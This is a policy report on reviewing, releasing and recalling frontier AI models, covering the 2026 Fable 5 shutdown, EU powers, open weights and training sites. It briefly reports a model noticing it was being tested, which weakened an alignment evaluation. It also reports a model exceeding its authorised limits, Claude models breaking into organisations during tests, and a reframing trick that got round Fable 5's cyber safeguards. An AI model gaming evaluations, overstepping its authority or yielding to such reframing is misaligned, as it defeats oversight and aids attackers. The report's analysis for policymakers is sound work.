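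The opposite rule, like EPA's for new chemicals, would create a queue instead. If reviewers finished 24 reviews a year and received 36 submissions, the backlog would grow each year by 12 models, or six months of work.

Money affects this choice as much as legal drafting does. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and argues it needs at least $100 million a year. The American AI Security Act instead gives the job to the NSA, which has secret intelligence about foreign hackers but would still need people who know how to test models.

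De Mooy prefers release by default. Officials who wanted to restrict a model for longer would have to name the law that allows it and give their reasons. That works reasonably well for a hosted model, because officials can finish the review after release and the developer can still withdraw the model. For open weights, a missed deadline could do permanent damage. A legislature could copy the EU's rules for contained work with modified organisms, which treat a regulator's silence as consent only when the danger is low. Developers could then release hosted models once the deadline passed, but would need written consent to publish weights.

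### What reviewers can find in a few weeks

Outside testers have often had less than 30 days. METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about a week before its release in February 2025. It had three weeks with o3 and o4-mini that April, but it used only simple software to help the models with tasks and expected that more work would have brought out better performance. It also couldn't read the models' internal reasoning. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning and answered questions about training, though METR couldn't verify many of the answers.

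More time for the same tests adds little if a model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before release. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour in its preliminary work, but concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

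Rare failures are also hard to catch. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real organisations in about one run in 23,500. If each run has the same independent probability p of such a failure, the chance of seeing at least one in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A reviewer who made 1,000 runs would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one. To reach 95 per cent, the reviewer would need roughly 70,000 runs, or more than 2,300 a day for 30 days. Even this is optimistic, because the break-ins happened on a system that someone had left connected to the internet by mistake, and a careful reviewer would probably have disconnected it.

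Reviewers could instead inspect the developer's records, as Anthropic did when it found its six cases. A month is long enough to search stored test runs for signs of trouble and check whether the developer's published results match them. Reviewers can also compare a model with its predecessor on known cyberattack or biology tasks and try established methods of getting past its filters.

Reviewers will miss some problems. Anthropic put Fable 5 through safety evaluations before releasing it, but another company found a way round its safeguards soon afterwards. A pass therefore means that reviewers found nothing unacceptable with the methods and time they had. Sexton, who supports compulsory review, agrees that clearing a model is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants oversight to continue after release.

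### Limited release as a middle stage

A developer can learn more by releasing a model to a few customers before everyone else. Anthropic has kept Claude Mythos Preview at this stage since April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Even after the wider release, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI keeps the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

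A limited release gives defenders a head start, but a short one may not help much. Suppose partners repair a tenth of the remaining flaws in their software each week. After two weeks, about as long as GPT-5.6's preview lasted, 81 per cent of the flaws would remain, compared with 35 per cent after ten weeks. The real rate depends on the software and on how quickly its users install repairs, so an authority should ask partners for evidence of progress before choosing a date for general release.

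How trusted partners use a model also reveals little about how criminals will use it. A bank looking for flaws in its own systems has little reason to try to remove the model's safeguards. A limited release can show whether the model behaves reliably in ordinary work, but the developer still needs people to attack the model deliberately.

The government may have its own interest in who gets access to a model. Claw Times, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview partly because extra demand might hamper the government's own use of it. This is a reason to give the decision to an agency that doesn't use the model.

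A developer can also decide not to release a model at this point. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. No authority required OpenAI to do this. Tests before release can therefore still change a company's plans after it has paid for the training, but the outcome depends heavily on the company. A less cautious developer with the same results could have gone ahead, and Order 14409 would have allowed officials only to advise against it.

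A compulsory review might not have covered the problem either. The NSA reviews in the American AI Security Act would concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was exceeding its authority, which can be harmless or very damaging. If legislators want reviews to catch this kind of fault, they need to include it in what reviewers must test for.

### Delay and competition with China

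Trump said he rejected the May draft because of competition with China. If a model stays at the frontier for six months, a 30-day delay takes up about a sixth of that period. The American AI Security Act's maximum of 60 days would take up a third, and the 90 days in the May draft would take up half.

These figures assume that the developer would otherwise release the model on the day the review starts. But much of a review can overlap with the developer's own tests and preparations, as it did when officials previewed GPT-5.6 for a month. Limited release reduces the loss further because some customers can already use the model. The loss is greatest when a review begins late or has no fixed end, so developers should be able to submit an almost finished model and update it.

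Delay also reduces safety if it keeps a useful model from people who defend computer systems. This is a stronger argument for giving defenders early access, which both Order 14409 and Sexton's proposal include, than for releasing the model to everyone at once.

### Favouritism

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the rules. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know the threshold or the list of trusted partners. A small developer could therefore finish a model without knowing whether officials would want to examine it.

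Access to the models raises the same problem for customers. De Mooy counts roughly 100 approved organisations and no published criteria for joining them. A security company on the list can study a powerful model weeks before a competitor that isn't. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* points out that the order gives the government a role in deciding who gets this advantage.

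Officials could also favour one developer over another. Sexton thinks GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to Fable 5's, yet the government acted only against Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon. He doesn't show that politics caused the difference, and officials had received a specific report of a weakness in Fable 5. But without published standards, neither side could show whether the government had treated Anthropic fairly.

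Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but the developers would pay them. In December the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor that wants to keep its client may be lenient, which is another reason for an authority to appoint and pay evaluators itself. Published thresholds, written reasons and a right of appeal would do more than private auditing to prevent favouritism by officials.

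### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed advance review of films only with strict safeguards. The censor had to either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and had to prove that the film was unprotected. The courts then had to decide promptly.

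Anthropic's draft bill would fit these requirements well because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge. Under the Senate draft, the government could block the model first and leave the company to sue. That approach would be easier to challenge in court if judges treated releasing a model as speech.

It is unsettled whether they would. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence, holding that the code was speech and the licensing system an unlawful prior restraint. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that computer code could be speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that the law was aimed at what the program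 did, not at any idea it expressed.

Model weights are a harder case than source code because people can't read them to learn an idea, as programmers do with code. Still, researchers do study weights, and a developer might publish them as part of a scientific argument. A hosted model's output looks more like ordinary speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

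A narrow law would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge. Officials could defend a review of whether a model can hack into power stations as a rule about what the model does, but they would struggle to defend a review of whether its answers are politically acceptable. The classified threshold makes it harder to judge which kind of review a law creates, because a court would need to see the test to know what officials were measuring.

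### When a developer gains a right to release

A developer owns its model file as soon as training produces it, but ownership does not automatically include a right to sell. The constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes a person's property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a benefit counts as property only if the person has a legitimate claim to it under existing rules, so hoping for a licence is not enough. If a review law is already in force when a developer trains its model, the developer knows that officials may refuse to let it release the model.

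The government's legal position is weaker if it introduces the rule after a developer has paid for training. When courts decide whether a regulation goes so far that the owner deserves compensation, they consider its economic impact and what the owner reasonably expected when investing. A developer that paid for a training run under rules allowing immediate release could argue that a new ban upset its expectations. It might still lose, because courts give governments wide freedom to prevent serious harm and the developer could use the model internally or release a safer version. But the possibility of such a claim is a legal reason, in addition to the economic one, to announce a review requirement before developers commit to training.

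A review law should state in advance who may see a model's weights and test results, because those terms can affect a developer's claim over its trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's trade secrets as property. It found that the company had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the law let EPA use and disclose them, but might have one over data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality.

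An American agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before withdrawing the licence, although it can act faster when public health or safety requires. If a model is deemed approved because the review deadline has passed, its developer could gain the same protection before anyone has finished examining the model. A legislature that chooses release by default should therefore require the review to continue after the deadline and the developer to comply with the review's findings.

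## After release: hosted models can be withdrawn, published weights cannot

A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. The best test so far of a binding condition imposed after release came in June 2026, when the American government forced Anthropic to switch off two hosted models.

### Claude Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave a small group of partners Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Clubic's *Fable 5 coupé sur ordre de Washington* (2026), they asked the model to fix vulnerable code rather than look for flaws, and it had to find the flaws to fix them. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*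 (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the workaround.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. A source told *Fortune* that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

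The order did not apply to American users, but it covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became available.

David Sacks wrote that the administration had first asked Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and that Amodei refused. But a source familiar with Anthropic said nobody had previously told the company about a threat to national security. Both accounts could be true if officials had complained about the safeguards without describing the problem as a security threat.

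| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | Limited release to chosen partners |
| 12 June | Off for all users | Off for all users |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce allows access for organisations on a list |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Anthropic and officials discuss access for more partners |

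Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, came back before Fable 5. The letter of 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), gave access to the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense, because officials knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5 and try to get past its filters.

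### What the order achieved

The order removed both models from use almost at once, so a hosted model can be recalled, at least technically. In the earlier example, that puts r, the share of the remaining harm that recall prevents, close to 1. But Anthropic could not take back the answers users had received during the three days.

The order also led to a new, stronger classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

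It is less clear that the order removed a serious danger. Anthropic found that several other models could identify the same flaws when given the same tasks. It tested eight models on the one exploit, and all of them could reproduce it, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert who, according to Clubic, was the only outsider to have read Amazon's report, also denied that the technique was a jailbreak. Sacks claimed that the technique made a cyberweapon operable. Lutnick's letter contained no evidence that could settle the question. If Anthropic was right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same work with another model that day.

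*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return for the end of the controls, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also pledged to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for government research.

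Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, so the commitments are more than voluntary, although no law defines a breach. An order issued after one release therefore gave the government leverage over later ones. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

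A narrower order might have achieved much the same. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. While it improved the filter, Anthropic could have sent Opus 4.8 every request to find or fix software flaws, leaving Fable 5 available for other work.

### What it cost users

The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. InformatiqueNews' *Claude Fable 5* reports that European companies, researchers and health institutions testing the models lost access without notice or any right of appeal. The EU negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos, then lost it within days. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported.

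People who defend computer systems also lost a tool. By 15 June, three days after the order took effect, more than 120 security experts had signed an open letter against it. They argued that it took away a tool defenders used to fix software without depriving attackers, who could choose from many other models. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

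This objection is strong against an order based on an ability that other models share. It would be weaker if Fable 5 had given attackers a new ability, because they may need only hours to exploit a flaw that takes weeks to repair.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the ban shut out allied governments and their AI safety institutes, which weakened the evidence they would need in a shared crisis. It also argues that unpredictable decisions are bad for investors. Chinese developers moved quickly. On 13 June Zhipu AI launched its GLM-5.2 model, citing the episode, and Moonshot AI released an update to Kimi.

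Some of the disruption continued after the order ended, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic was still trying to reduce these mistakes when Fable 5 returned.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which govern what American companies may send abroad. It can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent many such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

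The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

It is also unclear whether anything was exported. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 gets answers to questions without seeing the weights or the code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

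Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a very large number of its answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. A skilled person can do that with a lot of work, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes that version. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a model's answer a controlled release.

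*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. The export rules apply most clearly to model weights, but users of a hosted model never receive them. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped with a cyberattack, but that could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Its members evidently doubted that existing law was enough.

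Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the required public notice process for controlling an emerging technology, whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. A good recall law would specify in advance how a developer can get an order lifted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process.

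### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has, since 2 August 2026, allowed the European Commission to request that a developer restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and take no further action. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92*.

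The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition, although all the measures must be "necessary and appropriate". A developer could argue in court that the Commission should have evaluated the model before taking one of these more drastic steps.

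This procedure would have given Anthropic published grounds and a chance to respond, neither of which it had in June, but it would probably have been slower. A withdrawal from the EU market need not affect users elsewhere, whereas the American order made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide.

### Copying a model in 14 minutes

None of these powers can retrieve a published file. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, or parameters, stored at one byte each takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 × 10^12 bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can copy it in 14 minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 23 hours.

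Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to switch off Fable 5. In that time, one 10-gigabit line could deliver six complete copies of this file of published weights, at about 14 minutes each. If everyone with a copy passed it to one new person every 14 minutes, one copy would become 1,024 in 2 hours and 20 minutes.

The model's weights would fit on a single 2-terabyte disk, but running the model takes more than a terabyte of fast memory, roughly what a server with eight high-end AI chips provides. Most people would have to rent such a server. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

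### Mistral Large 4 and the last chance to act

The French company Mistral offered a hosted preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026, and reports gave 27 October as the date for publishing the weights. On that schedule, outsiders could use the model for three weeks while Mistral could still withdraw it. A condition on publication would have to take effect before the weights went online. After that, the European Commission could fine Mistral or make it close the download page, but people who had already downloaded the weights would keep them.

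Three weeks is a short time for the EU's procedures. The Code of Practice sometimes gives a developer 15 working days after placing a model on the market to finish its report to the Commission. Fifteen working days from 6 October is 27 October, so a developer using this option on Mistral's timetable could deliver the full report on the day it published the weights, when the Commission could do little with it.

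The Code could avoid this by treating publication of the weights as a separate release and requiring a complete report several weeks beforehand. During the hosted preview, testers could attack the model, the developer could record what went wrong, and the Commission could read the results while publication could still be postponed.

### Encryption software and printable guns

Governments have tried before to control files that people could copy. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Federal officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. PGP kept spreading in the meantime. MIT Press printed its source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe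 later scanned printed code to rebuild a newer version.

The controls had more effect on companies, which had sales to lose. American browser makers offered foreign customers a weakened version with 40-bit keys, which allow only about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1997 a graduate student used a network of ordinary computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000, but many websites continued to accept the weak export-grade encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed how attackers could exploit it. The rules therefore delayed strong encryption in commercial products and left ordinary users somewhat less secure, but did not stop a free program.

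In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, published the design of a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to take it down, but by then people had downloaded it about 100,000 times and copies were on file-sharing sites.

Eight years after the takedown, the parties were still in court, though anyone could find the file. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), the government argued in 2021 that the group's claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the export of such files. The Commerce Department had taken over most of that work.

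Both cases suggest that an authority has little chance of suppressing a file after release. They are less useful for judging what it can do before release, because thousands of programmers could write encryption software and a hobbyist could design a printable gun, but only a few companies can train a frontier model. An authority can identify those companies and set conditions before they publish. A large model also needs costly hardware, so fewer people can run it than can run an email program.

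American export law would be poorly suited to this because it generally exempts software already widely available to the public. The Commerce Department made an exception to that exemption for ready-to-print gun files, but not for model weights. A Biden-era rule would have controlled the unpublished weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration announced its repeal in May 2025. The power used against Fable 5 might therefore not apply to an open-weight model once its weights were online.

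### What a delay can still buy

A condition imposed before publication can at least delay everyone's access to a dangerous ability, but the length of the delay depends on other developers. If a law delays one model by D months, and someone else publishes an equally capable model after T months, the public gains at most the smaller of D and T. For example, a one-year delay gains only three months if a developer in another country publishes a comparable model after three months.

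The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of T for a developer at the frontier. The research on threat actors cited earlier put this lag at six months to a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind on average. That December, the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests, and neither of the 2025 figures measures the lag for a particular dangerous capability, such as designing a pathogen.

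Amazon's technique shows how an average lag between closed and open models can mislead. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything in the one exploit that Fable 5 produced, so there was no lag for restrictions to preserve on that task. But the exploit was simple, so the result is weak evidence of how soon an open model will match Mythos 5's most advanced cyber abilities.

Defenders can use the time to repair software. If they fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each week, as assumed in the previous section, about 25 per cent of the flaws would remain after three months and 6 per cent after six. If a fifth of all flaws are in equipment that nobody updates, such as old hospital machines, and the others are fixed at the same rate, about 40 per cent would remain after three months and 25 per cent after six. No delay could bring the figure below 20 per cent.

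Repairs also go faster if defenders can use the closed model during the delay. The June order cut off their access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, which used up part of the head start that limited release had given them. In biology, companies that make DNA to order could use the delay to improve their screening of customers and sequences. But developing a vaccine or better hospital ventilation usually takes much longer than any lag in these estimates.

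Conditions on hosted models can help preserve the lag. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models by querying them systematically. A developer that detects and blocks accounts doing this makes it harder for others to copy its model's abilities into models whose weights they publish. The developer has to block them while the model is in use, because withdrawing the model later doesn't erase the answers already collected.

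### The case for open weights

Open weights let researchers examine a model directly and repeat each other's experiments on a version that doesn't change. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records to a technology company. Small companies can adapt it to a language or trade that large developers neglect, and they don't depend on one supplier's prices.

The Fable 5 order strengthened this case. Any European hospital using Fable 5 lost its model on 12 June because of a decision in Washington, while one using an open-weight model would have kept it. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch", and a Commission spokesman said the episode confirmed the EU's need for technological sovereignty. A government that can recall a dangerous model to protect the public can also use that power to cut off foreigners for political reasons.

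Supporters of open weights also argue that an authority should consider only the danger that publication adds. They say a ban protects nobody if people can already get the same help from a search engine or another model. The Commerce Department accepted much of this reasoning in July 2024, when its telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead.

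These are good reasons to allow most models to be open, but they don't justify one rule for both kinds of release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, yet they were very different as hosted products because filters outside the weights kept the public from using the most dangerous abilities. If Anthropic had published those weights, everyone could have had Mythos 5. A reviewer can therefore count a hosted product's filters in its favor, but should judge open weights by what they can do without filters.

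The consequences of a mistake also differ, so a single rule for hosted models and open weights would either keep many hosted models from users who could have tried them at little risk or allow some permanent mistakes with open weights.

A separate rule for open weights could favour large companies that host their models over smaller ones that publish them. Comparing each model with what is already public would reduce this unfairness. An open developer several months behind the frontier would often have little to prove, since its model would add little to existing dangers. However, as with updates to internal models, the authority would have to watch for small steps that added up to a large increase in danger.

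### When a released model changes

A review covers the version that reviewers saw. The version of Fable 5 that returned on 1 July had a new classifier, and CAISI had tested it, so in practice the product went through a second review. Developers change hosted models too often for officials to review every change.

Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI can submit a plan to the FDA that describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An AI authority could similarly let a developer tighten its filters or correct small faults under an agreed plan. The developer would need a new review before it loosened a filter, connected the model to powerful new tools or trained it further in a dangerous field.

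Someone other than the developer may also modify a model after release. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25.

That threshold would miss many modifications that take little computation. Suppose someone trains the 1.05-trillion-weight model on 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each, or 10^7 tokens in total. One pass through them takes at most 6 × (1.05 × 10^12) × 10^7 = 6.3 × 10^19 operations by the formula for training computation given earlier, or about three millionths of the threshold. Even this little training can alter how a model responds to dangerous requests.

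A much lower threshold would impose a provider's duties on students and small businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, and officials could not find most of the people who modify a model privately. Reviewers should therefore try cheap modifications before a developer publishes the weights. After publication, an authority can still require a new review from a company that hosts a modified version, because officials can find the company and it can switch the service off.

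## What conditions can attach to when a model has no fixed site

A frontier model has a site while its developer is training it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI data centre in operation in November 2026, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. It had overtaken Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which had about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch finds such sites through satellite images and permits, and can estimate their power from the cooling equipment outside.

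A finished model has no fixed site, because its weights fit on a disk and the developer can run copies in several countries at once. A condition on a place can cover much of the training, but later conditions have to apply to whoever holds, sells or uses the model.

### Who or what an authority can control at each stage

| Point of control | When it is useful | What an authority could require | Main gap |
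|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly before training | Export licences and records of buyers | Chips already sold |
| Data centre | Training, internal use and hosting | Physical security and access for inspectors | The building doesn't show whose model is running |
| Cloud provider | Training, internal use and hosting | Checks on customers and reports of very large jobs | Developers that own their hardware |
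| Developer | Every stage | Tests, security, audits and a way to stop | Copies that other people hold |
| Seller in a market | Release and afterwards | Reports, safeguards and withdrawal | Models that nobody offers for sale |
| User | After release | Limits on particular uses | Private users are hard to find |

The first three rows depend on hardware. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a legal definition based on training computation is directly linked to the hardware used, so a government could coordinate its rules for models with its rules for computing infrastructure. For example, a cloud provider could report any customer whose training job was likely to pass the threshold, and officials could compare that report with the developer's own notice.

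Hardware matters again after release, because a company that rents out servers can switch off a server running a very large open-weight model. But the company would first have to know what its customer was running, and many customers would object to that much monitoring.

### Can a developer split a training run between sites?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that training in one large data centre is a good place to apply controls because officials can easily detect the site and few companies own one. It also describes two ways this could change. A large company could spread a run across several of its own data centres, or volunteers could train a model together over the internet.

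Both are difficult because the chips must keep exchanging weight updates, several times a second in ordinary training, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. For a model with one trillion weights, a full update could be 2 terabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. A company with a private 10-terabit link between its sites could send it in 1.6 seconds.

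Newer methods reduce the traffic by letting each site train independently for longer between exchanges. If a training step took 10 seconds and the sites exchanged updates every 500 steps, they would have about 83 minutes for each exchange, which would be enough even on the slower connection.

The results so far are well below the frontier. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) reported that an earlier network of independent participants had trained models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) described a 72-billion-parameter model that participants had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and called it the largest run of its kind. By the formula given earlier, the run used about 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/20 of the EU's threshold and 1/210 of the 10^26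 threshold in American state laws. If such runs grew tenfold each year, which is only an assumption, they would reach 10^26 operations in a little over two years.

In a smaller run from July 2026, nobody ever had all the weights. *Agora* (2026), by Pluralis Research, describes how 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. People joined and left throughout, and each held only one part of the model. An authority therefore could not have ordered any single participant to protect the weights or run the required tests. It could have approached whoever organised the run and wrote the software, but a project without an organiser would be much harder to stop.

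Frontier training is more likely to be split between one company's own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Developers would do this because few places can supply so much power, though Epoch expects them to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) says Microsoft, Google and others are already building connected data centres of about a gigawatt each.

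Splitting a run this way doesn't hide it. Once complete, Colossus 2 should have the computing power of about 1.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI (2026). At about 10^15 operations per second for each chip, that is 1.8 × 10^21 operations per second. A tenth of that would still have exceeded the 10^20 operations per second at which President Biden's order required owners to report a cluster. Permits from separate local authorities are the weak point, because each authority would see only one building and might never learn that it was part of a larger run. Requiring the developer to report the whole run would solve that.

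### Can a developer move a run abroad?

Unlike a reactor operator, a developer can stop a training run, copy the latest snapshot to another country and continue there. But the developer needs a large enough data centre there. North America accounted for 80 per cent of the power in the giant data centres that companies proposed in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Many of those projects may never be built, and the figure excludes existing sites, but it suggests that developers won't soon have many equally good places to move a run.

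China has even less capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. A training run that took 90 days at Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years there, even if both sites used their chips equally well.

A company's threat to leave is therefore weak when a training run is about to start. It is stronger when the company is deciding where to build its next data centre, since it can compare the rules in several countries before spending anything. This gives a government that wants to impose conditions on the training site a reason to keep the burden on developers low, as security and notice requirements usually do.

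### Later training and everyday use

The first large run accounts for a shrinking share of a model's training computation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that training after that run once used about 1 per cent of the total. By 2025, industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 per cent, and many expected it to rise. That estimate is now old, and the pauses of 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning has become a large activity in its own right.

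Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across sites than the initial training run. Copies of a model can attempt tasks in different places and send back the results, which takes much less network traffic. A developer could do the initial run at a licensed site and much of the later training elsewhere.

Running a model can eventually take more computation than training it. Each token takes about a third as many operations in use as in training, so the totals are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion. If 100 million people each used 5,000 tokens a day, the model would reach that total in 90 days. The developer can run the model wherever it has chips, so a permit for the training site wouldn't cover this computation.

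### What a building permit can't tell an authority

An authority that approves a data centre learns how much power and water it will use, but very little about the models it will run. Epoch AI notes that developers may use the same data centre for experiments, training and serving customers. Several companies can also share it.

A data center's owner may not be the model's developer. SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. Anthropic also arranged to use Colossus 2 from June 2026. An official who had approved either building because of its owner's safety record would not have assessed Anthropic's.

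The building also lasts much longer than any plan for a model. If the completed Colossus 2 ran at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, it could carry out 10^26 operations, the threshold in American state laws, in about 38 hours. One permit could therefore cover hundreds of training runs above that threshold. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be complete in 2028, and nobody approving its construction could have known which models it would train.

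An authority could still use the permit to require security, as Smith's proposal does with its hardware licence. It could also require a tested way to cut power to the chips, and make the owner report each new large customer so that officials would at least know whose plans to ask for next.

### Rules that follow the place and rules that follow the market

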